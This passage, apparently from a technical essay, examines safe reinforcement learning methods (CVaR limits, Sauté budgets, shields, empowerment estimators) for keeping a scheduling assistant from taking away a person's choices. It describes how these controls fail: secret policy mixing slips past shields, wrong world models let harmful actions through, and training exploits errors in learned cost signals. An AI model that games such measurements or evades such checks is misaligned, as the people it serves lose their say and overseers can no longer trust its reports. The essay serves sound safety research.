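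Their method, Canary, combines this condition with constrained policy optimization. They compared it with similar trust-region methods that limit CVaR or count violations, and with plain PPO. The tasks were a simulated ant with a limited battery, a robot that steers around hazards, and a walk across a frozen lake with icy tiles. The constraint allowed total cost to exceed a cap in at most 2% of episodes. The table gives the share of 30 training runs that stayed within the 2% limit, on average, over the second half of training, with the reward in brackets.

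| Task | Canary | CVaR | Counting violations | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a battery | 100% (81) | 0% (123) | 0% (203) | 0% (1,321) |
| Robot among hazards | 87% (4.0) | 87% (6.4) | 0% (12.1) | 0% (69.0) |
| Frozen lake | 87% (0.67) | 53% (0.93) | 7% (0.96) | 0% (1.00) |

Canary was the most reliable method, or tied for most reliable, in every task, but it always earned less reward than the other trust-region methods. On the ant it exceeded the cap in only 0.2% of episodes, a tenth of what the limit allowed. It is dangerous to try to recover some reward by assuming that the totals follow a bell curve. Tangri and Calliess show that on the ant, a bell curve with the same mean and variance would have put the violation rate about two million times too low.

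They also extend constrained policy optimization's worst-case bound on violations during training. The bound contains the same factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is now the discount on costs, and it does not account for sampling error in the cost estimates. The experiments did not discount costs (γ = 1), which makes the bound infinite, so the evidence for safety during training comes from the measured rates.

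Canary's advantage depends on the cost rarely being zero. The person's shortfall in empowerment is zero on most days, so it would be as hard to estimate as a count of violations. The designer could use empowerment itself as the cost, but good days would then make up for bad ones again.

### When two acceptable policies make an unacceptable one

An assistant that narrows every day meets the floor on the worst fifth of days, and so does one that leaves on 90% of days and decides on 10%. An equal mixture of the two decides on 5% of days, narrows on 50% and leaves on 45%. Its worst fifth consists of the 5% of days on which it decides and another 15% on which it narrows to two slots. These days average 0.75 bits, which is below the floor. A mixture of two policies that meet the floor can therefore violate it, so the set of such policies is not convex.

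The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula explains why. For a fixed t, the expression is an ordinary average, so its value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the parts. CVaR is the largest of these values over all t. Each part can have a different best t, but the mixture must use a single one, so its CVaR can fall below the weighted average of the parts' CVaRs, just as a person's empowerment does when the assistant secretly mixes modes. The proof that a Lagrange multiplier can replace a floor assumed that a mixture's value is the weighted average of its parts' values, so it no longer applies.

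A chance constraint on single days doesn't have this problem, because the designer can score each day below the floor as 1 and every other day as 0, and limit the average score. The linear program and the Lagrange multiplier from the average floor then work unchanged. The problem returns when the constraint is on an episode's total. Suppose an episode lasts two days and the person must have at least 2 bits in total in 90% of episodes. The assistant can leave on the first day and decide on the second, or the reverse. If it averages the two plans by tossing a coin each day, the person has no say on either day in a quarter of episodes, more than the 10% allowed.

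Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply CVaR to single steps. They fix CVaR's auxiliary variable t, which leaves an ordinary CMDP, solve that with a Lagrange multiplier, and then search for the best t. They prove that this method gives the right answer if, for every t in some interval containing the best one, some policy stays strictly within the limit.

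The calendar fails this condition. At t = 1, the best policy narrows every day and earns 5, but no policy can raise the expression above 1 bit. For t slightly above 1, the best reward drops to about 2.6, and for t below 1, no policy meets the floor, so a search would have to land on t = 1 exactly. If the designer lowers the floor to 0.9 bits, the condition holds, and the best assistant decides on 2% of days and earns 5.1. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the result holds without the condition.

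Tests of the method used four simulated navigation tasks with small random errors in the robot's movements. The cost is the number of steps on which the robot broke a rule, averaged over the last ten episodes.

| Task | Cost, no limit | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, no limit | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
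| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Ten episodes are weak evidence about rare events. A robot that broke a rule in one episode out of four would still have ten clean episodes in a row about 6% of the time. The theoretical guarantee is only that the algorithm gets close to a point where small changes to t no longer help, and it applies to the mixture policy, not the last policy.

### A budget in the state

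A hard budget limits the total shortfall in every single run. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL* ("Sauté" comes from "safety augmented"), add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the full budget d, and after each step with cost c it becomes

z′ = (z − c) / γ

where γ is the discount on costs. Once z is negative, the assistant pays a penalty n at every step in place of its normal reward or cost. The constraint has then disappeared into the state and the reward, so any standard training algorithm can take over.

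Suppose the budget is 1 bit of shortfall for every ten days, without discounting. The calendar assistant can then decide the appointment on one day in each ten and narrow the options on the other nine, earning 5.5 points a day. This is the same reward as under the 10% chance constraint, but the person never loses the choice on more than one day in each ten. If deciding is worth much more on one day than on the others, the assistant can save the budget for that day, provided it knows z. Extra options for the person don't increase the budget, because a shortfall is never negative, but they can lower a Lagrange multiplier that is still updated after deployment.

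Discounting undermines this protection. With γ at 0.99, dividing by γ makes an unused budget grow by about 1% a day. After 459 days, a budget of 1 bit exceeds 100 bits, enough for the assistant to decide every appointment from then on. Sootla and colleagues use no discount on costs in their experiments. Without discounting, a fixed budget eventually runs out, so the designer of an assistant in permanent use would have to renew it at regular intervals.

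Sootla and colleagues call the resulting policies "almost surely" safe, meaning that they stay within budget with probability 1. Their proof assumes an infinite penalty for overspending and an optimal policy with finite expected cost, so at least one policy must stay within budget with probability 1. No such policy would exist if every mode of the calendar carried even a tiny risk of overspending.

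In practice the penalty n is finite. Suppose the calendar assistant has used up its budget with ten days to go, and a new mode earns 1 point more than "narrow" but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a shortfall. With n at 200, the expected loss is about 10 · 205 / 10,000, or 0.2 points, so the assistant takes the risk. The penalty would have to be about 1,000 to deter it. As n grows, the optimal value approaches the value for an infinite penalty, but Sootla and colleagues warn that in some settings the policy may not be a good approximation. In their tests on a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget. At 10,000 and above the number rose again, which they attribute to numerical problems.

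The experiments tested five trained policies per method, with 100 runs each. On a pendulum that had to swing upright without spending long at certain angles, every run stayed within budget when Sauté was combined with any of three standard algorithms, while some runs went over budget with methods that limit the average cost. On the double pendulum, those methods protected some starting positions at the expense of others, as the calendar assistant did with quiet and busy people. On a harder navigation task, a few Sauté runs went over budget, and average performance was lower. A CVaR limit on the worst 1% of runs came fairly close to Sauté on that task but failed on a robot arm.

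Staying within budget in all 500 runs does not establish that a policy will do so almost surely. A policy that exceeds its budget in one run out of 170 would pass such a test about 5% of the time.

The budget is only the starting value of z, so a policy trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 also stayed within budgets of 40, 60 and 80 without further training. With an empowerment floor, a person could therefore set their own budget after deployment, as long as the assistant can keep measuring their shortfall.

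The method offers no such protection during training. Unlike a shield, it does not block actions that would overspend the budget, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address training violations. If the calendar assistant practised on a real person, it would exceed the budget while learning to stay within it.

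## Shields: blocking actions that would take the person below the floor

A shield is a program that checks each of the assistant's actions before it takes effect. If an action could take the person below the floor, the shield removes it from the assistant's choices or replaces it. Unlike a penalty for shortfall, a shield stops the first "decide" day as well as the hundredth, provided that its model of the world is right. Researchers have tested shields on robots, simulated vehicles and games, but apparently not to protect a person's empowerment.

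### What goes in and what comes out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. Before training, the designer supplies a rule that every run must obey and a simplified model of the world. For each state and action, the model lists what could happen next, without probabilities. It must include everything the real world might do that matters for the rule, but it can omit the rest, including the reward. From the rule and the model, a program computes the set of states from which the assistant can obey the rule forever, whatever the world does. At run time, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead from the current state to another state in this set.

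One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because it could gain 6 litres before the valve may close again. The program calculates the 93-litre limit by planning ahead, since the rule doesn't include it.

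A preemptive shield gives the assistant a list of safe actions before it chooses. Under a floor of 1 bit, the calendar assistant would receive the list "leave, narrow". A post-posed shield checks the assistant's choice, lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. If it always replaced "decide" with "leave", an assistant that chose "decide" every day would earn 2 points a day. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the assistant submit a ranking instead, so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe action. If the assistant submitted "decide, narrow, leave", the shield would carry out "narrow" and the assistant would earn 5 points a day.

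In their tests, a program took two seconds or less to build each of the shields for two grid worlds, a driving task and the water tank. In the driving task, a car had to learn to drive around a block. It was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster.

### Looking far enough ahead

A shield for empowerment requires a value for the person's empowerment, E(s), in each state. The state has to include the assistant's mode, as it does when the assistant announces it. The simplest shield checks whether the next state meets the floor, but this isn't enough.

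Suppose a person has regular medical appointments and can choose among four slots each time, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment. The assistant can keep this arrangement or "consolidate" all the appointments at one clinic, which offers two slots for the first visit and assigns a fixed time for every later visit.

| State | What the assistant can do | E (bits) | V (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Stay, or consolidate | 2 | 2 |
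| New clinic | Continue to the fixed time | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed time | Nothing else | 0 | 0 |

The floor is 1 bit. A one-step check allows "consolidate" because the new clinic meets the floor. At the next visit, the only possible action leads to 0 bits, so the shield has no safe action left.

The last column looks further ahead. It comes from the recursion

V(s) = min( E(s), max over a of min over s′ of V(s′) )

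where a is the assistant's action and s′ ranges over every state that could follow. V(s) is the lowest empowerment the person will have from s onwards if the assistant protects them as well as it can and everything else goes as badly as it can. The shield allows an action only if V is at least b in every state that could follow.

To compute V, a program starts with V = E and repeatedly applies the formula to all states until nothing changes. Each round accounts for one more step into the future. In the first round, the new clinic's value falls to min(1, 0) = 0, and the open state's value stays at min(2, max(2, 1)) = 2. The second round changes nothing. The shield blocks "Consolidate" because it leads to a state with V = 0.

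The starting point matters because the equation can have several solutions. Here, a value of 0.5 for the open state would also satisfy it, since staying leads back to that state and its value of 0.5. Starting from E and working down gives the highest solution, which is the correct one.

The worst case in the recursion also includes the person's own choices. Suppose one option in the open state is a standing appointment, every Monday at nine from now on. If the person picks it, they have 0 bits of empowerment afterwards. The shield would therefore stop the assistant from offering it, which itself removes one of the person's options. A designer can avoid this by taking the maximum over the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and the minimum only over chance events. The shield then blocks only moves that leave the person no way to stay at or above the floor. It still blocks "consolidate",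 because nothing the person does at the new clinic keeps a choice open.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield that insists on the worst case blocks any action with even a tiny chance of trouble. Suppose now that the new clinic keeps offering two slots with 95% probability and switches to a fixed time with 5%. The recursion still blocks "consolidate". A probabilistic shield works out the risk instead. The risk R(s) is 1 in states below the floor, and elsewhere it is

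R(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′), summed over next states s′

This is the probability of ever falling below the floor if the assistant always takes the safest action. The shield allows an action if the sum for that action, which is its risk, is at most some threshold. "Consolidate" has a risk of 5%, so a shield with a threshold of 10% allows it.

But the threshold applies to each action separately. If the assistant moves the appointments to another clinic every month, with the same 5% risk each time, every move passes the check. After a year, the person has a 46% chance of being stuck with a fixed time.

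*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early probabilistic shield that compares each action with the safest one available. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action, where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the assistant may take up to twice the smallest possible risk. The shield never blocks the safest action, so the assistant always has something to do, but it sets no fixed limit on risk. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, the shield allows risks of up to 80%, and if the safest action has no risk, it allows only actions with no risk.

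Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy alone. When the limit is zero, the worst-case shield does both. Their counterexample can be adapted to the calendar. A fair coin determines whether the person has a busy year or a quiet one. In either kind of year, the assistant can take over the calendar for good, and the limit on the probability of doing so is 50%. A policy that takes over in only one kind of year is safe, but a policy that takes over in both is not. In a busy year, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in a quiet one. If it allows takeovers in both kinds of year, it breaks the limit, and if it blocks them in one kind, it interferes with a safe policy.

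Heck and colleagues then construct several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have taken the safest actions on the paths the run did not take. It adds up the extra risk taken so far, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it. In the monthly moves example, the first move adds 5% and the second 4.75%. A third would bring the total to 14.3%, so a limit of 10% allows two moves. In the example with two kinds of year, the optimistic shield counts each takeover as only 50% and allows both, which breaks the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It guarantees the limit, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as the worst-case shield.

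A designer can also take a middle course and divide the risk in advance, for instance by allowing takeovers only in busy years. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without breaking the limit. They also give a procedure that starts with only the safest actions and adds permissions from past episodes whenever the total risk stays within the limit. The shield can be updated only between episodes, because if it granted permissions during an episode, it would allow the takeover in whichever kind of year came up, and the total risk would again be 100%.

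*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the case where the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. Its method calculates the risks in advance and uses them to restrict the agent's actions, so the agent stays within the safety limit both during and after learning. The best policy the shield allows is also the best of all safe policies.

### Shields with an incomplete model

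Few designers know these probabilities for a real person's life. For the game Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues learned part of their model by recording how the ghosts moved in small mazes, then used the results to calculate risks in larger ones. They looked only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in a learned model build up over time and the risk of eventually being caught is often close to 1. The table shows how often the player won over 300 training games.

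| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ahead ten steps was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. A ten-step check could also fail to protect a person whose options shrink slowly. It would allow an arrangement that irreversibly leaves them with 0 bits of empowerment, but only after eleven steps.

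Recent methods try to look further ahead without a full model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) checks manoeuvres of several steps instead of single actions. A neural network learns from one-step safety signals to estimate the probability that a manoeuvre will finish safely. On simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking each step did, with about the same performance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's experience and updates the shield and the policy together. The method aims to keep the agent safe while data are still coming in, when the estimates are poorest.

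*ProSh* (2025) includes a measure of risk in the state, much as Sauté RL includes the remaining budget, and needs no model of the environment. Its guarantee during training depends on how accurately a second network estimates the risk of a backup policy, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. Because the estimates are least reliable early in training, the paper suggests future work on a safety margin that adapts to the network's accuracy. A calendar assistant that relied on such a network would therefore protect a person least reliably in its first weeks with them.

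### Barrier functions and reachability

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a program that controls a robot can't list every state. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the continuous counterpart of the recursion. It solves a differential equation for the largest violation that will occur under the best control and the worst bounded disturbances (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*). If the violation is the person's shortfall, a value of zero means that the assistant can keep the person at or above the floor. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and engineers have used the method in practice for systems with at most six. Neural networks can approximate the solution for much larger systems, including one with 112 variables, but according to the survey, it is a challenge to verify that such approximations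 preserve the guarantee.

A designer can avoid solving the equation by writing a control barrier function, which measures how close a state is to danger. The controller may then choose only actions that keep the function within its limit. If such an action always exists, the system never leaves the safe region. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar function called a safety index. For avoiding collisions, the index combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach, so a fast car counts as in danger while it is still some way off.

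An index for empowerment could likewise combine the gap between E and the floor with how fast E is falling. It would block "consolidate", because the person loses one bit in a single step, but it would also block a move to a clinic that offers two slots at every visit. The recursion can distinguish the two clinics because it uses a model of what comes next.

### A shield compared with a price

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared a shield with a Lagrange multiplier in *Learning When to Act*. Their learner had to keep a simulated machine balanced while adjusting the controls as rarely as possible. At each decision it chose both a control setting and how long to hold it. The machines were an inverted pendulum, a pole on a moving cart and a quadrotor drone flying in a vertical plane.

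The shield, which engineers call run-time assurance, predicted the tilt at the end of the chosen interval. If the prediction exceeded a limit, the shield switched to a standard backup controller and the shortest interval. The competing learner used the same prediction, but it was penalized rather than overridden when the prediction exceeded the limit. The penalty increased while this happened in more than 1% of steps. The researchers trained each method three times for a million steps and evaluated the best version from each run on 100 episodes. The table gives the share of time steps on which the actual tilt exceeded the limit, and the average time between adjustments, where longer is better.

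| Machine | Over the limit, price | Over the limit, shield | Interval, price | Interval, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 0% | 0.304 s | 0.385 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0% | 0% | 0.149 s | 0.308 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 35.40% | 0% | 0.188 s | 0.281 s |

The shielded learner was better on both measures, except for a tie on the cart. The final versions of the learner with the penalty were worse, at 43% over the limit on the pendulum and 59% on the quadrotor. Haroon and colleagues attribute the longer intervals to the override, which let the learner commit to them without guarding against violations.

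They say the zeros follow from the design "by construction", but they prove only that, in a linear approximation of the physics, the backup controller never increases a measure of the machine's distance from balance. The tilt can still grow briefly while this measure falls, so the proof alone doesn't guarantee that the tilt stays under the limit, and they call the safety seen in the tests empirical. They restrict the method to machines that must return to a known balance point, near which the approximation is accurate. They exclude navigation and systems whose workings are unknown, which would also exclude a person's calendar.

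In a harder test with a quadrotor that flies in three dimensions, neither the shielded learner nor a learner with a penalty had any violations. The researchers used a different learning algorithm for this test, and the proof did not hold at the shortest interval they chose. The penalty can therefore work well, and part of its failure in the other tests may be due to the learning algorithm.

### Training behind a shield

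A shield used during training protects the people the assistant practises on. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary decision problem still converge with a shield if the learner can observe the shield's state and a fixed rule chooses the replacement for each blocked action.

The resulting policy may not be safe without the shield, however. When a post-posed shield replaces "decide" with "narrow", the program can credit "decide" with the 5 points that "narrow" earned. The two then look equally good, so the assistant has no reason to stop proposing "decide". The program can instead punish the proposal, which discourages it but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training in either case. With a preemptive shield, the assistant never tries "decide" during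 training. A network that has learned that "leave" earns 2 points and "narrow" earns 5 might extrapolate to 8 points for "decide", and would then choose it once the shield was removed.

A policy can come to rely on its shield. In the run-time assurance tests, the shield was still overriding about 12% of decisions on the cart and the planar quadrotor when training stopped, although the best versions needed it less than 2% of the time. Haroon and colleagues also trained learners without a shield, which had to adjust the controls 1.27 to 1.84 times as often. They didn't report what happens when a learner trains with the shield and then loses it.

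A post-posed shield works with a finished policy, so a designer can also wait until deployment to add it. This protects the person who uses the assistant but not anyone who took part in its training. Adding the shield this late can also lose reward, because the policy never learned what to do with the floor in place. An assistant trained only to decide might have no useful ranking of the other two modes, and the shield might then pick "leave" every day.

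Ma and colleagues instead train the policy itself to respect the safety index, with a separate penalty weight for each state. In all their tests, the final policies had no violations, without any filter at run time. The method assumes a deterministic environment in which a safe action always exists, and it doesn't prevent violations during training. They also explain that an ordinary penalty often fails to reach zero violations because an agent that has stopped running into danger no longer receives the penalty and loses what it had learned about the danger.

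### What the guarantee depends on

If the new clinic always offers two slots in the designer's model, the recursion allows "consolidate" and the person loses their choice after the first visit. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield also allows every action once something happens that the model rules out. Their program counts that situation as won, because the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the model. To protect a person's empowerment, the designer could instead make the shield switch to its most cautious action.

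Some errors in the model do little harm. When Haroon and colleagues made the cart 30% lighter than the shield's model assumed, the machine stayed balanced, but the shield had to intervene in 14% of decisions. The shield also depends on the estimate of E(s), and an overestimate lets harmful actions through.

A shield that checks single actions can't detect secret mixing either. In the two-door example, obeying and swapping would each pass the check, although a secret coin toss between them leaves the person with 0 bits of empowerment. The shields of Heck and colleagues take a policy's action probabilities as input, so a similar shield could evaluate the mixture. But their results rely on the risk of a mixture being the average of the risks of its parts, and empowerment doesn't average this way. A saturated shield that permits two choices also permits any mixture of them, so one that permitted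 both obeying and swapping would permit the coin toss too.

The fallback action also has to preserve the person's options, and doing nothing doesn't always do that. Suppose a clinic assigns a time itself if it has no answer by Friday. If a shield blocks the assistant's messages and sends nothing, the person loses their choice of time. The shield also has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Haroon and colleagues set the tilt limit well below the point at which the backup controller would reach full power, so that it could still recover. A calendar shield would similarly have to step in while there is time to offer the person other slots.

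A strict shield can make the assistant useless. In one of the pendulum tests, the learner had to use a fixed interval of 0.4 seconds and could choose only the control setting. The shield replaced 81% of its decisions with the backup controller's. In a world where every action carries a tiny risk, a worst-case shield may find no safe action at all. Jansen and colleagues suggest weakening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress on its task and restoring it when progress resumes. But a shielded calendar assistant earns 5 points a day and never improves, simply because the shield enforces the floor. The rule could treat this as a lack of progress and let the assistant decide instead of the shield.

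## When the measurement is noisy

Every mechanism so far relies on a value for the person's empowerment, which is an estimate outside small examples. The estimate can be wrong in three ways. Sampling noise makes it change from one batch of observations to the next. Estimator bias shifts the average of many estimates, so repeating the measurement doesn't remove it. A wrong model of the person leads the designer to measure the influence of someone who behaves differently from the real person, and collecting more data doesn't fix that.

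The direction of the error matters most. If the estimate is 0.1 bits too low, the calendar assistant gives the person 0.1 bits more than the floor requires and earns 0.4 points a day less, because each bit reduces its reward by 4 points. If the estimate is 0.1 bits too high, the person averages 0.9 bits under a floor of 1, and the violation doesn't appear in the training records.

### Influence that appears by chance

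The simplest estimator counts how often each action led to each outcome and puts these frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Suppose a person asks for one of four time slots on each of 50 days, and the assistant ignores the request and books one of the four at random. The person has no influence, but 50 days spread over 16 combinations of request and booking leave only about three days for each. By chance, requests for nine o'clock will have preceded some bookings more often than others, so the formula will give an influence above zero. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes the same effect in recordings of nerve cells, where chance differences make a cell look more informative than it is.

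Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the approximate size of the error. With r actions, s outcomes and n samples, the estimate is too high on average by

(r − 1) · (s − 1) / (2n) nats

A nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. For four actions, four outcomes and 50 samples, the bias is 0.09 nats, or 0.13 bits. Subtracting the bias gives a corrected estimator, which averages about zero for a person with no influence, though roughly one in twenty estimates for such a person would still exceed 0.11 bits.

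The formula assumes that every action can lead to every outcome. When the assistant honours each request, each action has one certain outcome, and counting slightly understates the person's influence, by about 0.04 bits in 50 days. Counting is therefore most likely to overstate influence for people who have little.

The bias also grows with the number of outcomes. With 200 samples, an assistant that ignores the person and books one of four slots at random appears to leave them 0.03 bits of influence. If it books one of 20 slots at random, that rises to about 0.2 bits. Training on the uncorrected estimate would therefore reward pointless variety. Computing empowerment adds to the bias, because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm maximizes the estimated information over ways of choosing actions, including information that comes from chance patterns in the table.

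*Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data* (2019) suggests checking for bias by shuffling the data. Pairing each outcome with a random day's request removes any real connection, so any nonzero estimate is bias. The check can fail when the two variables are summaries of much larger ones, such as a network's summary of a complicated later state.

### Lower bounds with and without a guarantee

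Estimators based on neural networks usually aim at a lower bound on mutual information, which is the kind of estimate a floor needs. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show that some of them do not deliver one. A popular estimator called MINE trains a network f to give high scores to pairs of actions and outcomes that occurred together, and uses the inequality

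I ≥ E[f] − log E[eᶠ]

The first average runs over real pairs and the second over shuffled ones. The inequality holds for exact averages, but the program averages eᶠ over a limited sample, and the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. Since the formula subtracts this logarithm, the result can be too high. Poole and colleagues conclude that these estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

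Contrastive estimators avoid this problem, but their estimates cannot exceed log₂ K bits, where K is the number of actions in the batch. For each outcome, they divide the score of the action that led to it by the average score of all K actions. That action is one of the K, so the ratio is at most K. With fewer than 16 samples, the estimate therefore cannot reach a floor of 4 bits. Even 16 are too few in practice. If a person chooses evenly among 16 options and always gets the one they pick, they have 4 bits, but the estimate would average about 3.2 bits even with a perfectly trained network.

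This error is in the safe direction as long as the designer trains the network on one set of samples and takes the estimate from another. Otherwise, a network that memorized 16 different pairs would give an estimate of 4 bits for a person with no influence. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the contrastive signal in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which subtracts one learned score from another. The difference can be too high if the network for the subtracted score is the less accurate of the two.

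*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that the noise in MINE and a related estimator grows exponentially with the true information. Even with a perfect network and 100 samples, the standard deviation is at least about 0.14 bits when the true information is 1 bit, and at least 4.6 bits when it is 10. Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators respect basic properties of mutual information, such as giving zero for unrelated variables. On images, no estimator passed every test. Estimators that model the probabilities themselves, the family that includes van der Heiden and colleagues' pedestrian signal, did poorly when the true information was low, which is where a minimum on empowerment is most likely to matter.

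Song and Ermon point out that an estimator that is wrong by a constant factor can still be useful for maximizing information. But if the estimator always doubles the true value, 0.5 bits of empowerment would satisfy a 1-bit floor.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on every method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound must hold with 99% confidence whatever the true probabilities are, it will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. This is because an event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never appearing in N samples, so the method must allow for unseen rare events that would make the true information small.

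With 50 samples the limit is about 18 bits, so it does not affect a floor of 1 or 2 bits. Certifying a floor of 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. The theorem applies only to procedures that assume nothing about the probabilities, so a designer who knows there are only four slots can do better.

### Measuring the wrong person

Wrong assumptions about a person's habits can make their effective empowerment look too high, but for a single choice they cannot make empowerment itself look too high. Assuming an even choice among four slots gives an effective empowerment of 2 bits, while the correct value for a person who nearly always takes the earliest slot is 0.63 bits.

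Both quantities can be too high if the designer's model is wrong about what the person knows. Suppose the assistant announces the result of its daily coin toss between "leave" and "decide" in a message the person never reads. The model assumes the person knows the result and gives an average of 1 bit, but a person who doesn't know it has only 0.45 bits.

The estimator that Yang and colleagues used in their grid worlds shows how much a model of a person can differ from the person. For each action the person could take, it simulates many three-step runs in which the person takes that action first and every agent then moves at random, and it counts where the person ends up. The simulated people in the experiment instead plan a route to a goal and follow it. Taken literally, Yang and colleagues' definition of effective empowerment would assign such people almost no empowerment, because an observer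 who knew the goal could predict nearly every step.

The assistant moves at random in these runs too. If it has learned to step in front of a person whenever they head for the door, the estimate does not reflect this habit until the assistant is in the way.

A wrong person model can also reduce harm by accident. In one condition, the assistant could freeze a bystander for three steps. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of environments when it tried to infer the user's goal, but in only 27% when it maximized the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the random model explains the gap, because an assistant that expects the bystander to move randomly has little to gain from freezing them.

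Tests with real people don't necessarily show whether the model is right. Van der Heiden and colleagues had 30 participants steer one pedestrian in a simulator and rate the robot, which they found more social than its competitors. This is evidence about the robot's behaviour but not about the accuracy of the empowerment estimates.

### Selection finds the errors

The errors so far concern one policy, but training compares many and selects those that earn more reward while appearing to meet the floor. Suppose 100 policies each leave the person 0.9 bits of empowerment, and the designer measures each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. About 16 of them will appear to meet a floor of 1 bit, and the chance that none does is about 3 in 100 million. The highest reading will be about 1.15 bits.

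The errors become worse when reward depends on empowerment. Suppose the 100 policies leave the person 0.01 bits, 0.02 bits and so on up to 1 bit, and that each additional bit lowers reward by 4 points. If the designer chooses the highest-reward policy that appears to meet the minimum, the person will typically end up with about 0.89 bits, because a large measurement error made that policy appear to pass.

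The errors in a learned signal are not even independent across measurements. The network makes the same mistake each time, so the assistant can learn to exploit it. The best evidence of the effect comes from experiments with a different cost. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons without too many unsafe events. For most of the robots, a network learned the cost from labels that marked which of two runs was better and which runs were unsafe. A Lagrange multiplier then enforced the limit on the learned cost. The table gives the true cost after training, averaged over five runs.

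| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | Standard preference model | Model trained on short segments | Li and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 8.20 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 20.05 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 4.26 | 37.51 |

The robots with the standard preference model exceeded every limit by 20% to 35%, although they appeared to satisfy the constraint they were trained on. Comparisons show which run is worse but not by how much. In these tasks a few runs are far worse than the rest, but the standard model predicted costs that were too symmetric, so it underestimated their average. The model trained on short segments probably overestimated the average cost. Its robots were safe but earned little reward, for example 5.78 on the goal task, compared with 23.50 for training on the true cost.

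Li and colleagues corrected the standard model with a "dead zone", which pushes the learned cost of every unsafe run a set distance past the limit. The model underestimated the cost when this distance was too small, and the robots became overcautious when it was too large. A floor learned from people's judgments would face the same difficulty. If someone reports having more say last week than this week, the designer can rank the two weeks but can't tell whether either reached 1 bit.

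### The price of a margin

A designer can allow for noise by demanding more than the floor. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says how much more. If each episode's empowerment lies between 0 and R bits, and the designer averages n independent episodes of a fixed policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is above the measured one minus

m = R · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

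In the calendar example, R is 2 bits, and δ is 0.05 at 95% confidence. With 100 episodes the margin is 0.245 bits, so the measured empowerment has to be at least 1.245 bits to establish a floor of 1 bit. At 4 points per bit, the extra 0.245 bits lower the reward from 6 points a day to 5.02.

Comparing many policies on the same data requires a larger margin. To have 95% confidence in all 100 candidates at once, the designer has to set δ to 0.05 / 100 for each.

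| Episodes | Margin, one policy | Best reward | Margin, best of 100 policies | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.245 | 5.02 | 0.390 | 4.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 5.69 | 0.123 | 5.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 5.90 | 0.039 | 5.84 |

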